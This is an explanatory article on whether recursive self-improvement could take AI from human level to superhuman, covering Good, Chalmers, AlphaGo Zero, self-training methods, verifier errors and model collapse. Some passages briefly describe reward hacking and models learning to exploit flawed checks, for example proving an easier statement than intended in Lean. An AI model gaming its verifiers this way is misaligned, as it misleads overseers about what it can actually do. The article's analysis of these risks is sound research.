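# From human-level to superhuman AI by repeated self-training: how fast it could happen and whether it would feel sudden

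## What is claimed: from human-level to superhuman in repeated steps

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If the process starts with AI about as capable as a skilled person, enough rounds could in theory produce AI far more capable than any person. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the simplest picture, in which the first model builds a faster, more capable successor, that successor builds a third, and the gains grow as the chain continues. As of June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, no AI system could design and build its own successor without significant human involvement.

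Some people who expect the process to work also think it would not feel dramatic. Each version would be only somewhat better than the last, people would get used to it, and nobody could name the day machines overtook them. But whether the process works, how fast it would run and how it would feel to people living through it are separate questions, and evidence about one is often little help in answering the others.

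### How developers make a language model

The systems in question are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training a model means adjusting its weights.

The first step is pretraining, in which the model is given an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Through a vast number of these corrections, the model learns grammar, many facts and a working command of programming languages. Because each correction moves the model toward what is already in the text, and people wrote most of that text, the model learns largely by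 imitating human writing.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as tests that a program must pass. A verifier is whatever decides that an output is good enough to learn from. A program that passes its tests earns the same score whether or not a human could have written it, so reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, has no built-in human standard.

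### What "human-level" means, and why the line blurs

Chess and Go programs became superhuman years ago, beating the best human players, but they could do nothing else. Human-level AI means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The older term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refers to roughly human-level AI, but definitions differ. OpenAI's requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Wikipedia's requires AI that matches or surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks. A writer at Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted both in early 2026 to dispute a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. The model still could not do some useful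 things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, thinks the term means less now that AI systems are already fairly general. It made sense when they only played chess and Go, he said in remarks that HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* relayed from The Guardian.

Beyond the dispute over wording, "human level" is hard to pin down because AI ability is very uneven. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same newsletter describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing. These are one commentator's judgements, but the pattern is familiar enough to have a name, the "jagged frontier". By the time a system matches skilled people at every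 task, it will be far ahead of them at many. "Human level" therefore better describes a period than a date, and for part of that period an AI may be superhuman at one half of a job and useless at the other.

### Milestones defined by the work they replace

One way around the problem is to ask which human workers an AI could replace. This is the approach of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he broke with OpenAI in 2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a ladder of milestones with a test for each. Two later posts each restate one of the tests more plainly, as a choice that a company would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) does this for the Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does it for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

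| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI company | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All the AI research there, including the choice of experiments | The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI |
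| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | The same range of tasks, far better than anyone | The AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

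The 2025 model adds a limit on computing power, allowing an AC to use at most 5% of the company's total and a SAR at most 1%. SAR differs from AC mainly in "research taste", the project's term for skill at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. SAR also requires a narrower range of abilities than TED-AI. An AI with poor vision, for example, might still replace every researcher at an AI company, and could then work on its own remaining weaknesses.

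For its ASI test, the project measures ability in standard deviations, which describe how far someone stands from the middle of a population. If the best human stood four standard deviations above the median professional, ASI would stand at twelve. No exam measures this, and the project itself calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Other writers define these levels differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts even an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, so one forecaster's date for "superintelligence" may correspond to another's date for SAR.

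### Two loops that share a name

"Self-improvement" can refer to two processes. In self-training, a model produces answers or tasks, a verifier selects the good ones, and the model or its successor trains on them. The improved model then produces the next batch. People still decide the model's architecture, how it learns and what counts as good. In the research loop, AI systems make those decisions too. They propose ideas, write the training code, run experiments and interpret the results to produce a new model.

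Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, classify ways of improving an AI system by what the system may change: the weights, the training data, the objective (what training rewards), the architecture (the model's internal layout) and the overall code. Pretraining changes only the weights. Self-training on the model's own outputs changes the weights and the data, and a model that also scores its own work changes the objective too. Recursive self-improvement, in their table, changes all five. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, wrote that model-written training data and models that judge other models' answers were already standard in frontier development, but that AI that redesigns its own architecture and rewrites its own code was at a very early stage.

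Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution that AI makes to improving a model, while others reserve it for a process that runs without humans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Under the broader definition, self-improvement began long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

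Self-training can nevertheless be one part of the research loop. Building a new model takes many kinds of work, including theory, coding, systems engineering, safety checks and finding new training data. An AI working as a researcher could, for example, write a harder set of mathematics problems, build a stricter verifier, and then run a round of self-training in which the next model learns from its own checked solutions.

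Self-training on a fixed set of problems stalls once the model solves them all or finds ways to fool the verifier. If the larger research loop around it works, that loop could change the problems or the verifier, or set self-training aside and look for a more efficient architecture. Success at self-training is little evidence that the research loop will work, since a Go program that improves by playing against itself has shown no ability to do AI research.

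### From Good to Chalmers

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the idea of machines designing better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good expected it to be built by 2000.

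His short argument leaves two gaps. It starts from a machine already far more intelligent than humans, without explaining how AI would get there from human level. It also shows at most that the next machine would be better, and ever smaller improvements can continue forever without adding up to much.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as the most intelligent human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

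The step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Neither does copying a brain in software, since a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original, though it might run faster. Chalmers thinks machine learning is different, because anyone who has a learning algorithm that reaches the human level can probably improve the algorithm or extend the training soon afterwards. An opponent would have to hold that humans happen to be at or near a limit, either of intelligence itself or of our ability to create it. Either would be an odd coincidence, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

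For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If every generation is 10% better than its creator, the 49th is more than 100 times better than the starting point. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that small differences in ability can make large differences in what someone invents, as between Alan Turing and an average person. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how design capacity grows with intelligence.

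Chalmers cautions that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails, so a claim about explosive growth means little unless it specifies what is growing. He therefore also gives a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. This version fits present systems better because their abilities are so uneven. The link is a weak point, however, since an explosion in programming skill need not bring an explosion in everything else.

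Chalmers's timeline is much more cautious than his argument's reputation suggests. By "soon after" he means within decades, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. His argument also holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for disasters, a lack of will to continue, or deliberate prevention. In a critical reply, Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was one such defeater, that human life may end long before any singularity.

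The idea has since moved from philosophy journals into the AI industry. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The sample is small, and experts can agree that an explosion could happen without thinking it likely.

### The case as four premises

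Put in terms of present systems, the full claim needs four things to be true.

1. The method can be extended. Whatever produces human-level AI, people or AI systems can develop it further and get something better.
2. The loop does not fade. Each generation's gain helps to bring about another of similar size, for as many generations as superintelligence requires.
3. There is no early ceiling. The tasks leave plenty of room above the best humans, and no shortage of computing power, data or reliable verifiers halts progress soon after AI passes them.
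4. The steps are small. Each new generation differs so little from the last that people living through the change experience it as gradual.

Premises 1 to 3 are Chalmers's, restated in modern terms. Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, since a loop whose gains gradually shrink and a loop that reaches a ceiling both look like a slowdown from outside. But the remedies differ, because more chips or better verifiers might raise a ceiling but would not by themselves make good ideas easier to find.

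Premise 4 has no counterpart in Good or Chalmers, whose arguments work whether the steps are large or small. It is a claim about experience, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended a version of it in an essay. The claim has some merit. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 (Isshiki), the editor of a Japanese technology site, recalls thinking that the excitement over ChatGPT was overdone, because to someone who had followed the field for years it looked like an extension of existing technology. It looked like a turning point only afterwards. Isshiki expects AGI and ASI to arrive in the same way. But ChatGPT startled the public, so how sudden a change feels depends a great deal on the observer.

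One can accept the first three premises and still reject this one. The simplest reason is that small steps can happen quickly. At one step a year, the 49 steps of 10% take about half a century to produce a hundredfold improvement, and people have time to get used to it. At one step a week, the same steps take less than a year, which hardly anyone would call gradual. Mowshowitz makes a related point when he grants that RSI has no single starting moment but still expects a recognisable stage at which progress keeps accelerating and humans are less and less involved.

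The steps do not have to be small. Chalmers imagines designers who see a promising kind of system very different from their current one and move to it directly, rather than through gradual improvements. Weston and Foerster similarly describe the history of AI research as a series of notable shifts, each following many smaller results and dead ends. AI systems that do research might find such shifts more often.

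Finally, the public sees only what companies release. If a company improved its models by 10% at a time but released only every tenth version, the public would see a sudden jump of about 2.6 times, while the company's staff would have seen ten small improvements.

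## How a model is trained on its own outputs

Self-training, the simpler of the two loops, needs a model, a supply of problems and a verifier. One round goes like this:

1. The model makes many attempts at each problem.
2. The verifier checks every attempt.
3. The developers' software keeps the attempts that pass.
4. The model trains on those attempts.
5. The updated model starts the next round, on the same problems or harder ones.

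For a programming problem, the verifier can be a set of tests. The software that runs a language model picks each token partly at random, so sixteen attempts at one problem give sixteen somewhat different programs. If each has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all sixteen fail is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so at least one succeeds about 81% of the time. On a harder problem, with a 1% chance per attempt, sixteen attempts find a right answer only 15% of the time, and getting to 81% takes about 168 attempts. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a model that misreads a problem tends to misread it again, so extra attempts help less.

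The sixteen programs are of little use until the verifier picks out the right one, and this step adds the new information to the loop. Running tests is much easier than writing the program, just as multiplying two prime numbers is easier than recovering them from their product. When checking an answer is easier than finding one, a model can improve on its first guess by generating several answers and checking them.

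Before a round of training, finding a good answer takes sixteen attempts and sixteen checks. Afterwards, the model's first attempt is more likely to resemble the one that passed. The next sixteen attempts start from this higher level, so they can solve problems that the earlier model almost always failed to solve. This depends on the model learning something general, since a model that only memorised the accepted programs would be no better at new problems.

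### Hex and Go, 2017

The first strong results from this loop came in board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a version called expert iteration, tested on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "expert" was a tree search, a program that simulates many continuations of the game before it chooses a move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that chooses a move from the current board without looking ahead.

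The researchers measured the two halves of the loop separately. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move, and the network trained on the search's choices in 400,000 positions. The trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search, so the fast network had caught up with the slow search. The researchers then used the network to steer the search toward promising moves. This guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Running the network halved the search's speed, but that was a small disadvantage, because the plain search won only 56% of games against the original version when given twice as many simulations.

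According to Anthony and colleagues, the pace of expert iteration depends on how much better the guided search plays than the current network, and on how much of that gap the next network closes. The size of the gap limits what the next network can learn from the search. If the search stops finding better moves than the network finds on its own, the next network has no improvement to copy and the loop stalls.

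DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the same idea on a much larger scale for AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that started with random weights and no human games. A single network took in the board and produced a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who would win, *v*. Before each move in a game against itself, the program spent about 0.4 seconds on a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The search produced move probabilities, π, that were usually better than *p*. At the end of the game, the rules of Go determined the winner, *z*.

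Training adjusted the network's weights, θ, to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small, which helps prevent overfitting. The network therefore learned from a slow search and a verifier that always identifies the winner correctly. The updated network then guided the search in the next batch of games.

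DeepMind ran this process twice:

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Network size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after several months of training. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after 36 hours. AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind also trained a network only to imitate human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within a day.

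After the longer run of 40 days, the network with search rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The network alone was still far weaker than the network with search, but the training loop worked because each network only had to be good enough to improve the next search.

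Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own summary, that each iteration improved the system slightly. The learning curve was smooth, yet within a day and a half the program went from random moves to surpassing the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. This precedent suggests that small steps may not leave people time to adjust, although Go is unusually well suited to self-training. The rules allow the result to be checked automatically and without error, a computer can simulate the game exactly, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

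### Carrying the loop over to language

Unlike a game of Go, most questions people ask a language model can't be scored by fixed rules. In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed one way around this, called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person can then delegate to copies of that model. Delegation serves the same purpose as search in Go. Christiano wanted to train very capable systems while keeping people in charge. The scheme relies on their judgement because no outside check confirms that the combined answer is right.

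STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), relies on known answers instead. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it fails, it is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, so hard problems also yield some training data. Nobody needs to write worked solutions, but the software checks only the final answer, so STaR would also keep faulty reasoning that reached the right one. Weston and Foerster list "reward hacking" (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the check) among the open problems of this family of methods. They also warn that the model's reasoning can drift away from human reasoning.

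The next step was large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made famous in 2025 with R1. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the purest form, the "zero" recipe, in which developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model without first showing it examples of reasoning by people or other models. The score depends only on the outcome. STaR discards failed attempts, but reinforcement learning can also use them, by making the model less likely to repeat them. People still supply the questions and the correct answers.

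### Gwern's account of o1 and o3

OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in 2024 and announced a much stronger successor, o3, at the end of that year. o1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern offered an explanation of how o1 had led to o3. He wrote that a model like o1 is valuable largely as a source of training data for the next model, rather than as a product (quoted in Willison, 2025). In his account, every problem that o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. If o1 reaches several dead ends before finding the answer, developers can cut them and train the next model on the clean version.

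This is expert iteration with text in place of board positions. Gwern argued that extra search improves a model's results quickly but soon reaches diminishing returns, after which only a better model can direct the search well. The Hex experiment fits that view, since guiding the search helped far more than doubling it. He also concluded that a company might keep its strongest model in-house to produce training data and sell smaller, cheaper models trained on that data. Outsiders might then never see the versions in between.

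OpenAI had said publicly that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning and that the model's accuracy rose when it reasoned for longer. It had not said that it trained o3 on o1's transcripts. Gwern inferred that from outside the company, partly by analogy with AlphaGo and partly from the excited tone of OpenAI employees' posts. His inference is plausible because the method he describes is close to STaR, which was already public. But he cautioned that until such training clearly improved skills far removed from the training problems, it might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its usual pace.

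### Models that set their own problems

As a model improves, it eventually stops learning from any fixed set of problems. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as *pᴳ* + (1 − *p*)*ᴳ*, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *G* is the number of attempts. With sixteen attempts, the probability is 19% for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, 85% for one it solves either 1% or 99% of the time, and almost zero for one it solves half the time. To keep improving, a model therefore needs a steady supply of new problems, each hard enough to fail at sometimes and easy enough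 to solve sometimes.

Zhao and colleagues had one model both propose problems and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and the system runs the program in Python to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky software packages, or give different outputs when run twice. It then hides one part and asks the model to supply the output, an input that would produce it, or the program. When the program is hidden, the model sees half of a set of example inputs and outputs and must write a program that also works on the other half, so it can't simply list the answers it has seen. The model gets a reward for solving a problem when Python confirms its answer. It gets no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets a larger reward the less often it succeeds. Its only starting example was a program that returns its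 input unchanged.

The researchers tested the trained models on human-written benchmarks, three in coding and six in mathematics. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on curated data, which used 57,000 examples, scored 1.8 points lower. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every practice problem had been about code. Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

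"Zero data" is a slight exaggeration. The starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and the conventionally tuned version of a related model scored 46.7 without any of this training. When applied to Meta's Llama 3.1, the method raised the average score only from 16.0 to 19.2, slightly less than training on human-written mathematics problems did. How much a model gains from training on its own problems seems to depend heavily on what it could already do.

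By late 2026, researchers had extended the approach from short puzzles to tasks that take many actions. Explorer-Zero, the system from Liu and colleagues, trains agents, which are models that act in an environment instead of only answering questions. One of its test environments, AppWorld, is a set of simulated apps that a program can operate. It is hard to invent a task there that is possible and to know when it is done. The proposer therefore explores first, announces a task, carries it out itself, and describes what it has achieved. The system saves the state of the apps at the end and at useful points along the way. A separate solver then starts afresh with only the description and succeeds if it brings the apps to the same final state. If it fails, it still earns partial credit for each saved intermediate state it reached, so even a group of sixteen failed attempts can provide something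 to learn from. The proposer's reward for difficulty is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed. ALFWorld is a simulated household and ScienceWorld a simulated science laboratory, both described in text. The AppWorld model had 30 billion weights and the others 4 billion.

| Training | AppWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
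| None | 25.2 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| Self-set tasks only | 59.7 | 85.1 | 42.9 |
| Human-written tasks only | 62.7 | 95.7 | 49.6 |
| Self-set tasks, then human-written ones | 69.2 | 98.6 | 63.3 |

Human-written tasks alone still worked better than the proposer's tasks alone, but on AppWorld the difference was only three points, and that benchmark's data had taken its builders five months to generate. Training on both kinds of task worked best, though those models also trained for longer, which may explain part of their lead. The quality of the check mattered too. In a simpler version, the proposer invented AppWorld tasks without exploring, and the system treated the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct. That version reached only 29.5%, hardly better than no training. Using tasks that the proposer had actually carried out raised the score to 45.8%, and subtasks with partial credit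 accounted for the rest of the gain. Switching to tasks the proposer had carried out changed both the tasks and the check, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

None of these agents is superhuman, and people built the environments they trained in. The literature survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that most published work stays with tasks where software can check the results. *G-Zero* (2026), however, tries to extend the method to open-ended writing. A model can also produce text for its own pretraining. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had a model generate extra pretraining text from a fixed stock of human text, without help from a finished chatbot.

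### What verifier errors do to the next round

Outside games and formal proofs, verifiers make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. False negatives waste good attempts, but false positives are more dangerous for self-training because the model learns from the wrong answers.

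Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at problems it solves 10% of the time, about 100 right answers and 18 wrong ones pass, so about 15% of the passing answers are wrong. If it makes 1,000 attempts at problems it solves 1% of the time, about 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones pass, so about two-thirds are wrong.

| | 10% chance per attempt | 1% chance per attempt |
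|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all accepted | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 990 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | About 20 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 85% | 34% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns, but wrong answers are so common on the harder problems that the few it accepts outnumber the right ones. With sixteen attempts at one of these problems, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer is about 27%, against 15% for finding a right one. Making more attempts doesn't improve the mixture, because right and wrong answers accumulate in the same proportion.

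The effect on the next round depends on the kind of mistake. If training made the model reproduce the accepted answers in exactly the proportions above, its success rate would rise from 10% to 85% on the easier problems and from 1% to 34% on the harder ones. Real training changes a model much less in one round, but the direction would be the same.

If the verifier's mistakes are random, so that any wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing each time, the second round raises the share of accepted answers that are right to more than 99% on the easier problems and about 96% on the harder ones. Each round multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by fifty, so after enough rounds most accepted answers are right even if few were at the start.

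But many automatic checks make the same mistake every time. A set of tests that doesn't include an empty list will pass every program that fails only on empty lists. Suppose the 2% of wrong answers that passed all share a flaw like this. After one round, 66% of the model's answers to the harder problems have the flaw, and the verifier accepts all of them, so a second round changes nothing. The model is still right 34% of the time on these problems and 85% of the time on the easier ones, but its measured success rate is 100% on both. If the flawed answers are easier to produce than the right ones, reinforcement learning may increase their share further.

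Cai and colleagues treat verifier errors as random noise, with a fixed rate for each kind of error, and adjust training to account for those rates. Their corrections improved reasoning with both artificial and real verifier errors. Finding which accepted programs fail on an empty list still requires a better check, because the corrections only account for average error rates. If the verifier passed only 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 2%, about 91% of the accepted answers to the harder problems would be right after one round.

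Practising on easier, related problems first also helps, since it may raise a model's success rate on the hard problems from 1% to 10% before it trains on them. In Explorer-Zero, the proposer aims for problems that the solver gets right 50% of the time, which avoids problems so hard that most of the answers marked correct are wrong. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer most for problems that the solver almost never gets right. This is tolerable because Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python, which rarely gives the wrong result. With a less reliable verifier, the same reward would steer the model toward the problems where it is most likely to learn something false.

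## Whether self-training can pass the human level, and how long the crossing takes

AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players by training on its own games. Critics give four reasons why language models might not do the same. Models get worse when they train on their own text. Reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities that pretraining already supplied. Most valuable work has no easy way to check the results. And once a model is better than any person, nobody can write examples for it to learn from.

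### Models that train on their own text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. Each generation's output drifted further from the original text. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church-building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

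The researchers call this "model collapse", and it affects rare content first. Suppose one article in 1,000 concerns some obscure topic. If a model reproduces that proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 articles, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers the topic (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In that case, a model trained only on those articles gets no information about the topic, and no later generation can recover it.

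The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports what happens when all the original data is kept and each generation's output is added to it. In a simple statistical model that can be analysed exactly, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old, but stays below about 1.64 times its first-generation value if the data accumulates, however long the process runs. This is because the newest batch at generation *n* is only 1/*n* of the data, so its noise counts for 1/*n*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

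Neither team filtered the text, whereas self-training keeps only the attempts that pass a check. AlphaGo Zero didn't collapse, because the rules of Go supplied new information about who had won each game. But the check doesn't preserve variety. If a model can prove a theorem in ten ways but usually uses one, training on its accepted proofs can make the other nine rarer, even though all ten are valid.

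### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Yue and colleagues (2025) found signs of this narrowing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested pretrained models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the models did better after reinforcement learning. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more.

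An invented example shows how both can be true. Before training, a model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only A. On this view, reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model by making good answers more likely, without adding any that the model could not already produce.

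Longer training, however, seems to give models new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts it got. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the original was already strong, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

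The distinction also matters less for long pieces of work. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps in a row and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99.99%, it will complete the proof about nine times in ten. By making the model more reliable at steps it could already do, training has given it the ability to complete proofs that it practically never finished before. Sharpening could therefore greatly extend what a model can do, provided that checks by people or by the model itself catch errors along the way.

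### Work that is hard to check

A test suite checks a program in seconds. A drug trial can take years, and a company that changes its strategy may never find out whether the change helped. If each round of self-training has to wait a year for results, ten rounds take ten years, however fast the model runs. Competent people also disagree about whether a given novel or legal argument is good.

Developers can use another model as the judge, often with written marking criteria. That makes checking quick again, but a judge that overrates confident prose will overrate it every time. More rounds of training won't correct this mistake, just as they won't correct program tests that omit the empty list. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that it is easier to construct a hard challenge and verify the answer than to solve it. Explorer-Zero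 uses this when it sets its own tasks, but the tasks need a definite end state to compare against, and most writing, management and teaching has none.

Even in mathematics, a check may cover less than people think. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. It also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

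The mismatch is probably harmless here, but it could matter in training. A model rewarded whenever its Lean code runs without errors could learn to prove an easier statement than the one its developers intended.

### When no human examples remain

Forethought, a research organisation, addresses the last of the four objections. It considers a "software intelligence explosion", a research loop that runs inside a data centre and speeds up through better software while the supply of chips grows slowly. Forecasts of such an explosion extrapolate past gains in training efficiency, the ability to get the same results from less computing power and less data. The loop therefore doesn't need ever more data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

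Quality is a bigger problem. Some past efficiency gains probably came from better data, which people supplied. Developers filtered out poor text, paid experts to demonstrate their work, and built practice environments from human-written software. Forethought calls the best data obtainable this way the "human-quality ceiling". To go above it, AI systems would have to make better demonstrations than any that exist, mostly by using scarce computing power to think for longer.

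Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax", in which an AI could match human researchers on the techniques it inherited but fall below them on the ones it created. Present models understand the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't make up for it, because models need far more examples than people do. Developers could generate a large body of examples or find learning methods that need fewer, but either would take time and computing power.

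Forethought mainly argues that these obstacles slow every step by about the same factor, so they don't stop the steps from getting shorter. The table shows an invented case in which, without these obstacles, each step would take half as long as the one before.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data problem | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.25 months |
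| The delay factor doubles each time (2, 4, 8, 16) | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |

In the second row progress still accelerates, and even an endless series of steps would finish in 36 months instead of 24. In the third row progress no longer accelerates. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether good data gets harder to make at each level, or is only harder to make than it was when humans could supply it. Forethought assumes the latter and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, though it has no measurement to support this judgement. Some indirect support comes from the many areas where data quality has been approaching the human ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which Forethought thinks plausible, the effect of data problems is probably small.

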